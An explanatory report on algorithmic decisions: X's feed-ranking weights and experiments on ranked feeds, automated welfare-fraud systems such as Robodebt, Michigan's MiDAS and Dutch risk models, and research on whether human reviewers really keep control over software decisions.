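Under Elon Musk, who bought the company in 2022 and renamed it X, the company disclosed more about its ranking. The formula it released in 2023 included the weights, and it had updated the file once by the time Narayanan wrote about it. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. In August 2026, X released much more code, including the weights for its current "For You" feed, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

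For each request, the system gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model based on Grok, the language model developed by Musk's company xAI, makes about sixty predictions for each post. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a commentator's reading of the August code, gives some of the weights:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Reply | 5 |
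| Copying the link | 20 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so some readers were wrong to conclude from them that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to have much influence on the score. If a viewer has a 0.1% chance of reporting a post, the score falls by 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like adds.

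The system then reduces a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user doesn't follow to 75%. After further filtering, about 35 posts reach the user.

X has continued to change the weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* tracked the penalty for a predicted "not interested" response, which rose in four steps from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in December. The first two increases were exactly 10% each, which suggests somebody picked a round percentage. Mick also found that the public code leaves out at least one switch, so outsiders can't be certain which features are running. In October Musk announced two more changes to the ranking, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

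People at both companies therefore made many deliberate decisions about ranking, and some critics argue that the designers hold the real power. But no one at X decides which posts an individual user sees. No employee made that kind of decision before ranking either, so the companies had no human judgement of their own to delegate. Ranking took over part of a choice that users had made themselves when they chose which profiles to visit or which accounts to follow, and then how far to scroll.

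Users may respond to posts they don't want to see, so software that predicts their responses doesn't necessarily leave them in charge. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports a randomised experiment comparing Twitter's ranking with a newest-first feed, in which users answered questions about the posts. The ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced the hostile posts but may have reinforced echo chambers, where people mostly see views they already hold.

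### What happened when researchers switched ranking off

During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to test unranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram. They randomly assigned consenting users to either a newest-first feed or the usual ranked one for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023).

Users without ranking spent much less time on both platforms and were less active there. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer posts that were uncivil or contained slurs. Ranking had evidently been limiting some untrustworthy material while promoting some uncivil posts. Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues detected no effect on users' political attitudes or on polarisation.

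Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues challenged part of this in a 2024 letter to *Science*. They pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation, which changed the ranked feed while the experiment was running. For part of the study, the comparison group therefore had an unusually cautious version of the ranking. This could account for some of the difference in untrustworthy posts. It also makes the result on attitudes less informative about ordinary times, because the ranking that was switched off was milder than usual.

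Removing ranking may also fail to reveal its full effect, because people in the experiment had already used a ranked feed for years. If it had influenced their opinions or the accounts they followed, three months without it might not undo those effects.

### What happened when researchers switched it on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching from a ranked feed to a newest-first feed and the reverse, which was possible because X let users choose between them. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, without X's involvement. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the newest-first one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about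 seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

In each cell below, the first figure is for people who kept their original feed and the second is for those who switched.

| | Switched to ranking | Switched to newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% → 82.1% | 80.5% → 78.9% |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% → 25.2% | 23.4% → 22.4% |
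| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% → 11.7% | 9.8% → 10.0% |

All three differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. That alone wouldn't prove that the effects were unequal, since a real effect can go undetected in a small sample, but the group that lost ranking was about three times as large as the group that gained it. On a combined measure of political opinions, switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04. An equal and opposite effect would have been −0.12, well outside that range.

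Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to what users did while ranking was on. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. Some users who switched to it began following conservative activists, whose posts they would still have received after switching back. Among people who started with newest-first feeds, those given ranking would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts in a newest-first feed than those who weren't.

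This is a plausible but unproven explanation for the lack of an effect on attitudes at Facebook and Instagram. People who had chosen the newest-first feed were older and more likely to have a college education. The difference remained after adjusting for such characteristics, though an unmeasured trait, such as a stronger wish for control, might explain part of it. The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and neither switch changed people's party loyalty or their feelings towards the other party. The results cover one platform during one summer, and its owner can change the ranking at any time.

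Reordering posts can have effects that don't show up in a comparison between ranking turned on and ranking turned off. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) left X's ranking on but moved posts expressing partisan hostility up or down. Users who saw fewer of these posts rated themselves about 5 points less angry while using the feed, and those who saw more rated themselves about 5 points angrier. These changes didn't last beyond the experiment. Users opened the site about as often in either case, which fits what Facebook found when it stopped counting angry reactions.

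### The right to a feed without profiling

European law gives users a way to refuse personalised ranking. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. That version could rank posts by date or by overall popularity, for example. Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users change their choice directly and easily, and Article 25 bans designs that manipulate users or impair their ability to choose freely.

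Facebook and Instagram offered a feed that wasn't based on profiling, but the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom (2025) said that Meta had hidden it behind a logo and that Instagram users who found it lost direct access to their messages. The app also returned users to the default, profiled feed when they closed and reopened it or moved to another section.

Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and on 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in its favour. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that moving from one section to another was not a deliberate decision to return to profiling, and that making people choose repeatedly would wear them down. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the unprofiled option easy to find and have it stay on until the user changed it.

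Meta replied that this would require radical changes taking six to twelve months, and argued that any order should expire after the Dutch parliamentary election at the end of October. According to Bits of Freedom, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal postponed the deadline to 31 December, two months after the election that had made the case urgent. Meta changed the apps for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, but about 4% still had the old version until at least mid-March.

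By then Meta had appealed. It dropped most of its objections the day before the hearing and argued mainly that the case had not been urgent. On 10 March the appeal court upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million, as Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds* reported. Meta then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but not their findings of fact. Fabbri notes that a victory for Meta could bring back the old design in the Netherlands. The order covers only Dutch users, so users elsewhere in the EU still have that design.

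The number of people who use the unprofiled option isn't publicly known. In August 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, was seeking outside experts to help find out how often users switch. The closest available figure comes from the X experiment, where 24% of participants were already using the newest-first feed. The participants were active American users of a different platform, and they could switch feeds by choosing a clearly labelled tab.

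## Welfare fraud detection: how software came to accuse people

A person accused of welfare fraud can lose the income they live on. Welfare agencies use some software to select claims for an official to investigate, and the official must still establish whether anything is wrong. Other software makes the finding automatically. It compares records, calculates a debt or records a fraud, and sends the claimant a demand. A selection mistake puts an innocent person through an investigation, while a mistake in an automatic finding costs them money unless they notice it, understand it and prove it. Michigan and Australia automated their findings within two years of each other.

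### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every two weeks, because the benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers report pay to the tax office for the whole year, or for the part of it that someone worked. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of figures through an automated scheme that became known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved, describes the method:

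1. The system took a person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. It divided that income evenly across the fortnights.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. It asked the person to explain any difference.
5. If the person couldn't show that the average was wrong, the department treated it as their real income and demanded repayment.

For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 in total, then lose her job and claim benefits from January to June. She correctly reports that she earned nothing in those 13 fortnights. But A$26,000 spread over the year's 26 fortnights is A$1,000 each, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no job. In a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned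 above A$100.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

She owes nothing, but over 13 fortnights her apparent debt is A$5,850, and a 10% penalty, which the department called a "recovery fee", raises it to A$6,435. An expert who wrote a report on averaging pointed out on Austaxpolicy that the method suited students particularly badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

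To disprove a debt, a person would need payslips, possibly from five years earlier, but the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people had moved and never got the letter. Others confirmed online that their employer's annual figure was correct, without being warned that the system would then average it and raise a debt. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

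### The checks that officers used to make

These figures come from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview. The department had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only started an investigation. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Officers used income averages too, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the person had agreed that the average matched their real income.

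That left hundreds of thousands of mismatches unexamined, and officials assumed they hid large debts. The new plan covered 866,857 of them from three financial years. At the old rate, officers would have needed 43 years to review them. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Robodebt's share was A$1.1 billion before costs, according to Cabinet papers, or about A$1,270 per case, so the plan could work only if staff spent very little time on each case.

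According to the Commission, this reasoning had two errors. A mismatch didn't necessarily mean an overpayment, since the annual total and the fortnightly reports could both be correct. And the 20,000 files that officers already reviewed each year were the most promising, so they had probably yielded most of the money. Evidence to the inquiry also indicated that there was very little actual fraud in the welfare system.

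The department deliberately designed the scheme to remove officers from the process. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The online system worked so badly that the department later had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries, and the scheme never came close to its promised savings.

### Who approved it, and what they knew

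Employees of the Department of Human Services came up with the scheme in 2014. They consulted the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. Its in-house lawyers said that averaging earnings might not be lawful, because the law set benefits by what a person actually earned in each fortnight. According to separate policy advice, debts calculated this way might be wrong.

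On 12 February 2015 officials sent the proposal to two ministers, with a note that it would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed it eight days later, agreeing that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the legal change. By early March the version for Cabinet said that no new law was needed. It didn't mention averaging, and it said that income would be assessed in the same way as before. Cabinet's spending committee approved it on 25 March.

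Morrison knew that the plan still relied on averaging and that his department had called for legislation. The Royal Commission found that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the advice had apparently reversed. The Federal Court of Australia quoted this finding in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It also found that in 2017 Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other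 four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions made to it were not admissible in a criminal trial.

The officials who proposed Robodebt meant to have software handle most cases without staff, and ministers approved a plan to do so. Robodebt is therefore a counterexample to the idea that decisions drift to software without anyone deciding to delegate them. But when Cabinet approved the plan, it did not know how the system would calculate debts.

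### Four years of warnings

In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact after receiving a letter, so the system could be expected to average the incomes of most of the others. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. By the new year, newspapers had reported on many people with demonstrably wrong debts and on a young man's suicide. The national council of welfare charities wrote to the minister to explain why averaging produced errors.

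When the Ombudsman investigated, Social Services first supplied a new legal opinion in favour of averaging and withheld the 2014 advice against it. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but claimed that the scheme had since changed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. Ministers then cited that finding whenever anyone questioned whether the scheme was legal.

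People could also appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The department followed each ruling in that person's case and kept averaging everybody else's income. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other claimants couldn't easily use them. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised.

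Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department avoided a ruling on averaging by recalculating the debt as zero. But it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's second-highest law officer, who confirmed in September that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on them that November. More than two years had passed between an appeal that cancelled one debt and the ruling that stopped the method.

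According to the court, the government claimed A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid a total of A$751 million. The government refunded the payments and cancelled the remaining debts. Compensation has taken longer. A first settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022. After the inquiry uncovered documents that the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen, the lawyers negotiated a second settlement, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people will share a further A$475 million, less costs that include A$35 million for the company that funded the litigation.

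People who paid money towards an unlawful debt can usually take a fixed A$1,750 or apply for more if they can document their losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, schedules the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the individually assessed ones to start in mid-2028. The scheme was supposed to save money, but its total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

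### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency automated a more serious accusation, fraud. Under state law, fraud requires an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission, so whoever makes the finding must judge the claimant's intent. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency left much of that judgement to the US$52 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS).

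Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had reasons to want an automated system. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes a state in financial trouble after the 2008 crisis. The agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that it might have overlooked millions in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

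MiDAS began by looking for claimants with reported income. Employers reported earnings by quarter, and the software spread each quarter's total evenly over its weeks, as vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* records. Someone who earned US$5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then lost the job appeared to have earned US$400 in each of the 13 weeks, including the nine weeks of unemployment. Australia's Robodebt scheme later made the same error.

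The software then sent a questionnaire. Failing to return it or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The system could then generate the notice and begin collecting the money. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that a person could carry out one or more of these stages, except generating the questionnaire, so not every case was fully automatic. In the cases that were, the agency's records showed a claimant who had moved house and missed the questionnaire as having lied on purpose.

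The system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. An initial state review found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). That figure is often quoted as the error rate for the whole system, but a fuller review by the agency in 2017 found errors in 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings and in 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. Staff involvement improved the results, but the two groups may also have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much.

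The agency's collectors took claimants' wages and tax refunds, and some claimants lost their homes or went bankrupt. When claimants challenged the accusations, their lawyers discovered that the agency could offer no evidence. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's findings, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

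A suit backed by the United Auto Workers union ended in a settlement in 2017. Claimants began another in 2015, and it took almost nine years. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that the vote was four to three and that the court had never specifically allowed damages for such violations before. The state agreed to pay US$20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people who had been falsely accused shared the settlement, receiving roughly US$6,700 each before legal fees, on top of earlier refunds.

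### Why agencies want help choosing cases

Welfare agencies can't investigate everyone, so they need a way to choose, and selection software provides one. The older ways have flaws. An anonymous tip may come from a vindictive former partner. A caseworker may be suspicious of people who speak the language badly or seem nervous. Random checks treat everyone alike, but most of the effort goes to claims that are in order. A model, like a credit scorecard, is at least consistent, and the agency can test it for bias, which is hard to do with a hunch.

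Even a useful model mostly flags innocent people. Imagine 10,000 claimants, of whom 500 have been overpaid, and enough staff for 500 investigations. Random selection would find about 25 of the overpaid claimants. A model three times as good would find 75. The other 425 people investigated would have done nothing wrong, and 425 overpaid claimants would be missed. A high score is therefore a reason to check a claimant's file, but a poor reason to assume that the claimant committed fraud.

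The training data has a gap like the one in lenders' records, because agencies rarely chose at random whom to investigate. If caseworkers checked single mothers more often than other people, the data will include a larger share of single mothers' errors than of other people's.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, using parents' own estimates of their income and hours of care, and corrects the amount later. Pressure to check claims more strictly grew in 2013, after a television report revealed that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits they were not entitled to. The known loss was only about €4 million, but the fraud caused a political uproar.

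That year the authority began using a risk classification model on benefit applications. The model had learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it gave each new one a score between 0 and 1. Its inputs included income, family circumstances, and whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Applications with the highest scores went to a member of staff for review.

The reviewers could see that an application had scored highly but not why. If they had been given a reason, such as unusually long childcare hours for a part-time worker, they would have known what to check and might have cleared the parent in a few minutes. Without one, they had to treat the whole application as suspect. They also could not tell that nationality had contributed to the score.

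The authority argued that nationality had some connection to eligibility, because foreign nationals must be living in the country lawfully to receive the benefit. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument in 2020 because the authority didn't need nationality to assess the risk that a claimant was ineligible. The regulator found the practice unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

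The model was only one part of the childcare benefits scandal. Much of the damage came from how officials and courts read the law. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €500 of her own contribution could have to repay all €10,000, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that approach until 2019. Human investigators, working without a model, also treated about 300 families as suspects and suspended their payments because the families used a childminding agency that was under suspicion.

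A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. It is not known how many of them first came under suspicion because of a risk score, so the evidence does not support attributing the whole scandal to an algorithm, as some accounts do.

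### The SyRI judgment

Another Dutch system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), combined far more data. It let public bodies pool records on work, taxes, property, debts, benefits, education and other matters, then search them for combinations that suggested fraud. An agency replaced names with codes before the first comparison. The social affairs ministry then received the identities of the people who matched, analysed their data further and sent "risk reports" to the participating bodies. A report marked someone as worth investigating but didn't establish fraud, and the ministry could keep it on a register for up to two years. Parliament had authorised the system in law. The authorities used it in poor neighbourhoods.

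Several civil society groups and two individuals sued. The government refused to reveal the risk model, arguing that people who knew the indicators could change their behaviour to avoid detection. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it. But it found that the law contained too few safeguards for such a serious intrusion, and it couldn't check the government's description of how the system worked. It also saw a risk that concentrating on poor areas would reinforce prejudice.

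The ruling matters for selection software in general because the court counted the risk report itself as a significant effect on a person's private life, whatever an investigator did with it afterwards. The government didn't appeal. The court struck down SyRI's legal basis but did not ban risk scoring, which cities were already doing with their own models.

### What journalists found in Rotterdam's model

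Rotterdam used one such model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine Wired obtained the model and its training data from the city, access that outsiders almost never get. They could then alter one fact about an imaginary person and see how the score changed.

The model combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. It used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, children, neighbourhood, relationships and ability in Dutch, as well as caseworkers' opinions of how people presented themselves. Being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch tended to raise the score. The city didn't include ethnicity, but ability in Dutch conveyed much of the same information.

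For some fields, the model took into account only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise for someone's effort had the same effect as a complaint about it. Caseworkers had no reason to think that these comments would affect a person's chance of being investigated for fraud.

People with high scores could face questions about their bank statements and private lives, or a visit to their homes. Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year, before the journalists published their analysis in 2023. Rotterdam deserves some credit for disclosing much more than the other cities the journalists asked. It is not known whether those cities' models were any better.

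### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to build a model that avoided these faults. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on the project in 2025. The city designed its system, Smart Check, to screen new welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators. Officials hoped to find more errors with fewer investigations, and to replace caseworkers' gut feelings with something more consistent.

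The designers used only 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. They left out sex, age and nationality, along with obvious proxies such as postal codes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so a caseworker could see which ones had raised a score, as the Dutch tax officials could not. The city paid outside experts to review the system and consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project.

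Tests on past cases showed that the first version was still biased. It was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with a migrant background, although it had no information about nationality. In response, the team reweighted the training data. For example, if investigators had found errors in 60% of one group's past cases and 40% of another's, reweighting would give some cases more influence and others less until the two rates matched. Reweighting greatly reduced the difference in wrongful flags.

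In 2023 the city tested Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, but was no better at identifying the applications that deserved investigation. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations, in which case no adjustment to the old data could have guaranteed a fair result. With so few cases, some of the differences between groups may also have been due to chance.

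Amsterdam dropped the project late that year, after spending roughly €500,000, and went back to having caseworkers choose. The caseworkers may have been unfair, since nobody had tested them as thoroughly as the model, and part of the original case for Smart Check was that their choices were inconsistent. The city could stop easily because it had tried the software before depending on it, and its caseworkers were still doing the job.

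### Systems still in use

Michigan kept using MiDAS after ending automatic fraud findings. Between January 2020 and December 2022, the agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed 72.7% of them, partly through rules in MiDAS, according to audit figures reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site. The agency hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement and planned to have it running by 2025.

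Other countries have also kept using selection software since the Dutch scandals. France's family benefits agency scores households to decide whom to check, and in October 2024 fifteen organisations asked the country's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. Britain's welfare department uses machine learning to flag some requests for advance payments. In its own analysis, released in late 2024, the department found that the system selected people at different rates depending on their age, disability and nationality. The department said that staff always make the final decision.

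In Australia, the Royal Commission recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, publish the rules for experts to examine, and give those affected a clear way to seek review. It also asked the government to consider a body with the power to audit such systems. In 2025 the Ombudsman found that an automated system for enforcing jobseekers' obligations had unlawfully cancelled the payments of nearly a thousand people, because it did not allow for the discretion that officials have had by law since 2022. Centrelink, the government's benefits service, resumed payment cancellations in October 2026, although welfare groups warned that legal concerns remained unresolved (*Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards*, The Point, 2026).

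## Whether a human reviewer keeps the decision

Britain's welfare department defends its fraud software by saying that staff always make the final decision, and many other organisations say the same of theirs. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for people to oversee such software. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the intended protection. But in Michigan, fraud findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as fully automatic ones. How much reviewers help depends heavily on the conditions they work under.

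### What a reviewer needs

Human review can become a formality even if a person sees every case. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue in *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) that a reviewer needs the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the software's output.

Time is the easiest of these to measure. A loan officer who has eight hours to review 300 recommendations can spend 96 seconds on each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can either check 48 and accept the other 252 unread, or skim all 300.

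The reviewer also needs information that didn't come from the software. If the software has an applicant's income wrong and her screen shows the same figure, the recommendation will look sensible however long she studies it. A payslip would reveal the mistake.

Even with the applicant's payslip, a reviewer has to know how to assess an application and what the software is likely to miss. In *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), the German research institute HIIG reports that some bank employees didn't know whether their system used fixed rules or AI. HIIG warns that these employees may accept recommendations uncritically or doubt them too much.

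Some reviewers know enough to disagree with an automated decision but aren't allowed to change it. Many of the German banks use a traffic-light system, in which green means approval, red means refusal and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff have met the customer and can see the score, but they can't change a green or red result. One adviser recalled assuming that the bank couldn't offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a caseworker told him to process the application manually.

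Permission to override an algorithm's recommendation also means little if using it is burdensome, as it was for the property managers who used RealPage's software. A loan officer whose employer examines only the loans she approved against an algorithm's advice has a reason to follow the advice even when she thinks it's wrong.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it.

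In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave participants a simulated flight task. Some participants had only their instruments, while others also had a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When the computer failed to mention a problem, the people who had it were more likely to miss the problem than those with only instruments. Some also followed the computer's wrong advice, even though the instruments contradicted it and they had learned in training that the instruments were reliable.

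Similar errors occur outside the laboratory. Green cites research on London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system. The officers judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a match that was clearly wrong.

People can also make the opposite mistake: after seeing an algorithm err, they may ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people who received an algorithm's advice were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the algorithm alone.

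Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) tested whether untrained people could spot false matches made by commercial face recognition systems. At the strictest setting, they caught about 80%. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but reviewers were worse at spotting the remaining ones, presumably because those faces look more alike.

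The 80% figure also has a price. The reviewers' sensitivity, or *d*′, was about 1, which means that false and correct matches looked different to them by about one standard deviation. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the share of correct matches they wrongly rejected follows from

$$d' = z(\text{false matches caught}) - z(\text{correct matches rejected})$$

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations. Since *z*(80%) is 0.84, the second term must be about −0.16, which corresponds to 44%. A police force that relied on such reviewers would discard nearly half of its correct matches in order to catch four-fifths of the false ones.

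### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a software fault. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a score from 1 to 20 to help staff on its child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. A score of 18 or more for a child's risk of later removal from home marked the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it. But a fault fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros where the county's records had other values, so staff sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low, which no researcher could ethically have arranged.

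De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 calls and compared the scores that staff saw with the ones the model should have produced. If staff had followed the displayed score blindly, calls with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was correct. Instead, the results for displayed scores of 11 to 15 were:

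| | Staff ordered an investigation | Social workers then opened a case |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Displayed score correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Staff were evidently finding the more serious calls by means other than the tool, and the social workers who visited the families tended to agree with the staff's judgments. Staff also took some account of the tool, since the share of calls investigated among those that qualified for the mandatory mark rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it.

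Staff were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory mark and 57% of those given it by mistake, compared with 45% of calls in general. Staff may have investigated some of the wrongly marked calls because of the mark, although many of those calls had probably come close to qualifying for it. Most of the scoring errors were also small, and the corrected score was only a model's estimate, so the study can't show how often staff were right about a child.

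### Kentucky's judges

A Kentucky law of 2011 required judges to consider a risk score when deciding on bail. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, found that the law changed judges' bail decisions at first but only slightly increased the release of defendants, and that the effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. The judges still controlled bail decisions in practice as well as in law.

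Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, isolated one part of the same reform. Kentucky's judges already received predictions of whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date. From June 2011, if the predicted risk was below a cut-off, they also received a recommendation not to demand money for release. Judges could therefore receive that recommendation for one defendant but not for another with nearly the same predicted risk.

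The advice increased lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, even though the prediction behind it was the same as before. This suggests that judges used the system for more than information. Albright argues that judges who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature that had introduced it if a released defendant committed a violent crime. The pattern fits this explanation, but Albright inferred the motive from the judges' decisions.

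These findings are compatible with Stevenson's. Albright compared defendants who were covered by the new advice with those who weren't, between 2011 and 2013, while Stevenson tracked the whole reform's effect over time. Waiving money bail also differs from releasing someone, since some defendants can pay bail and others stay in jail for other reasons.

Judges' independence didn't necessarily make their decisions fairer. Albright found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendations than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants followed the advice less often. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often override advice to release people, which raises the number in jail.

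### Following advice when it suits

The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested another possibility, that people follow advice when it agrees with what they already believe. In their experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

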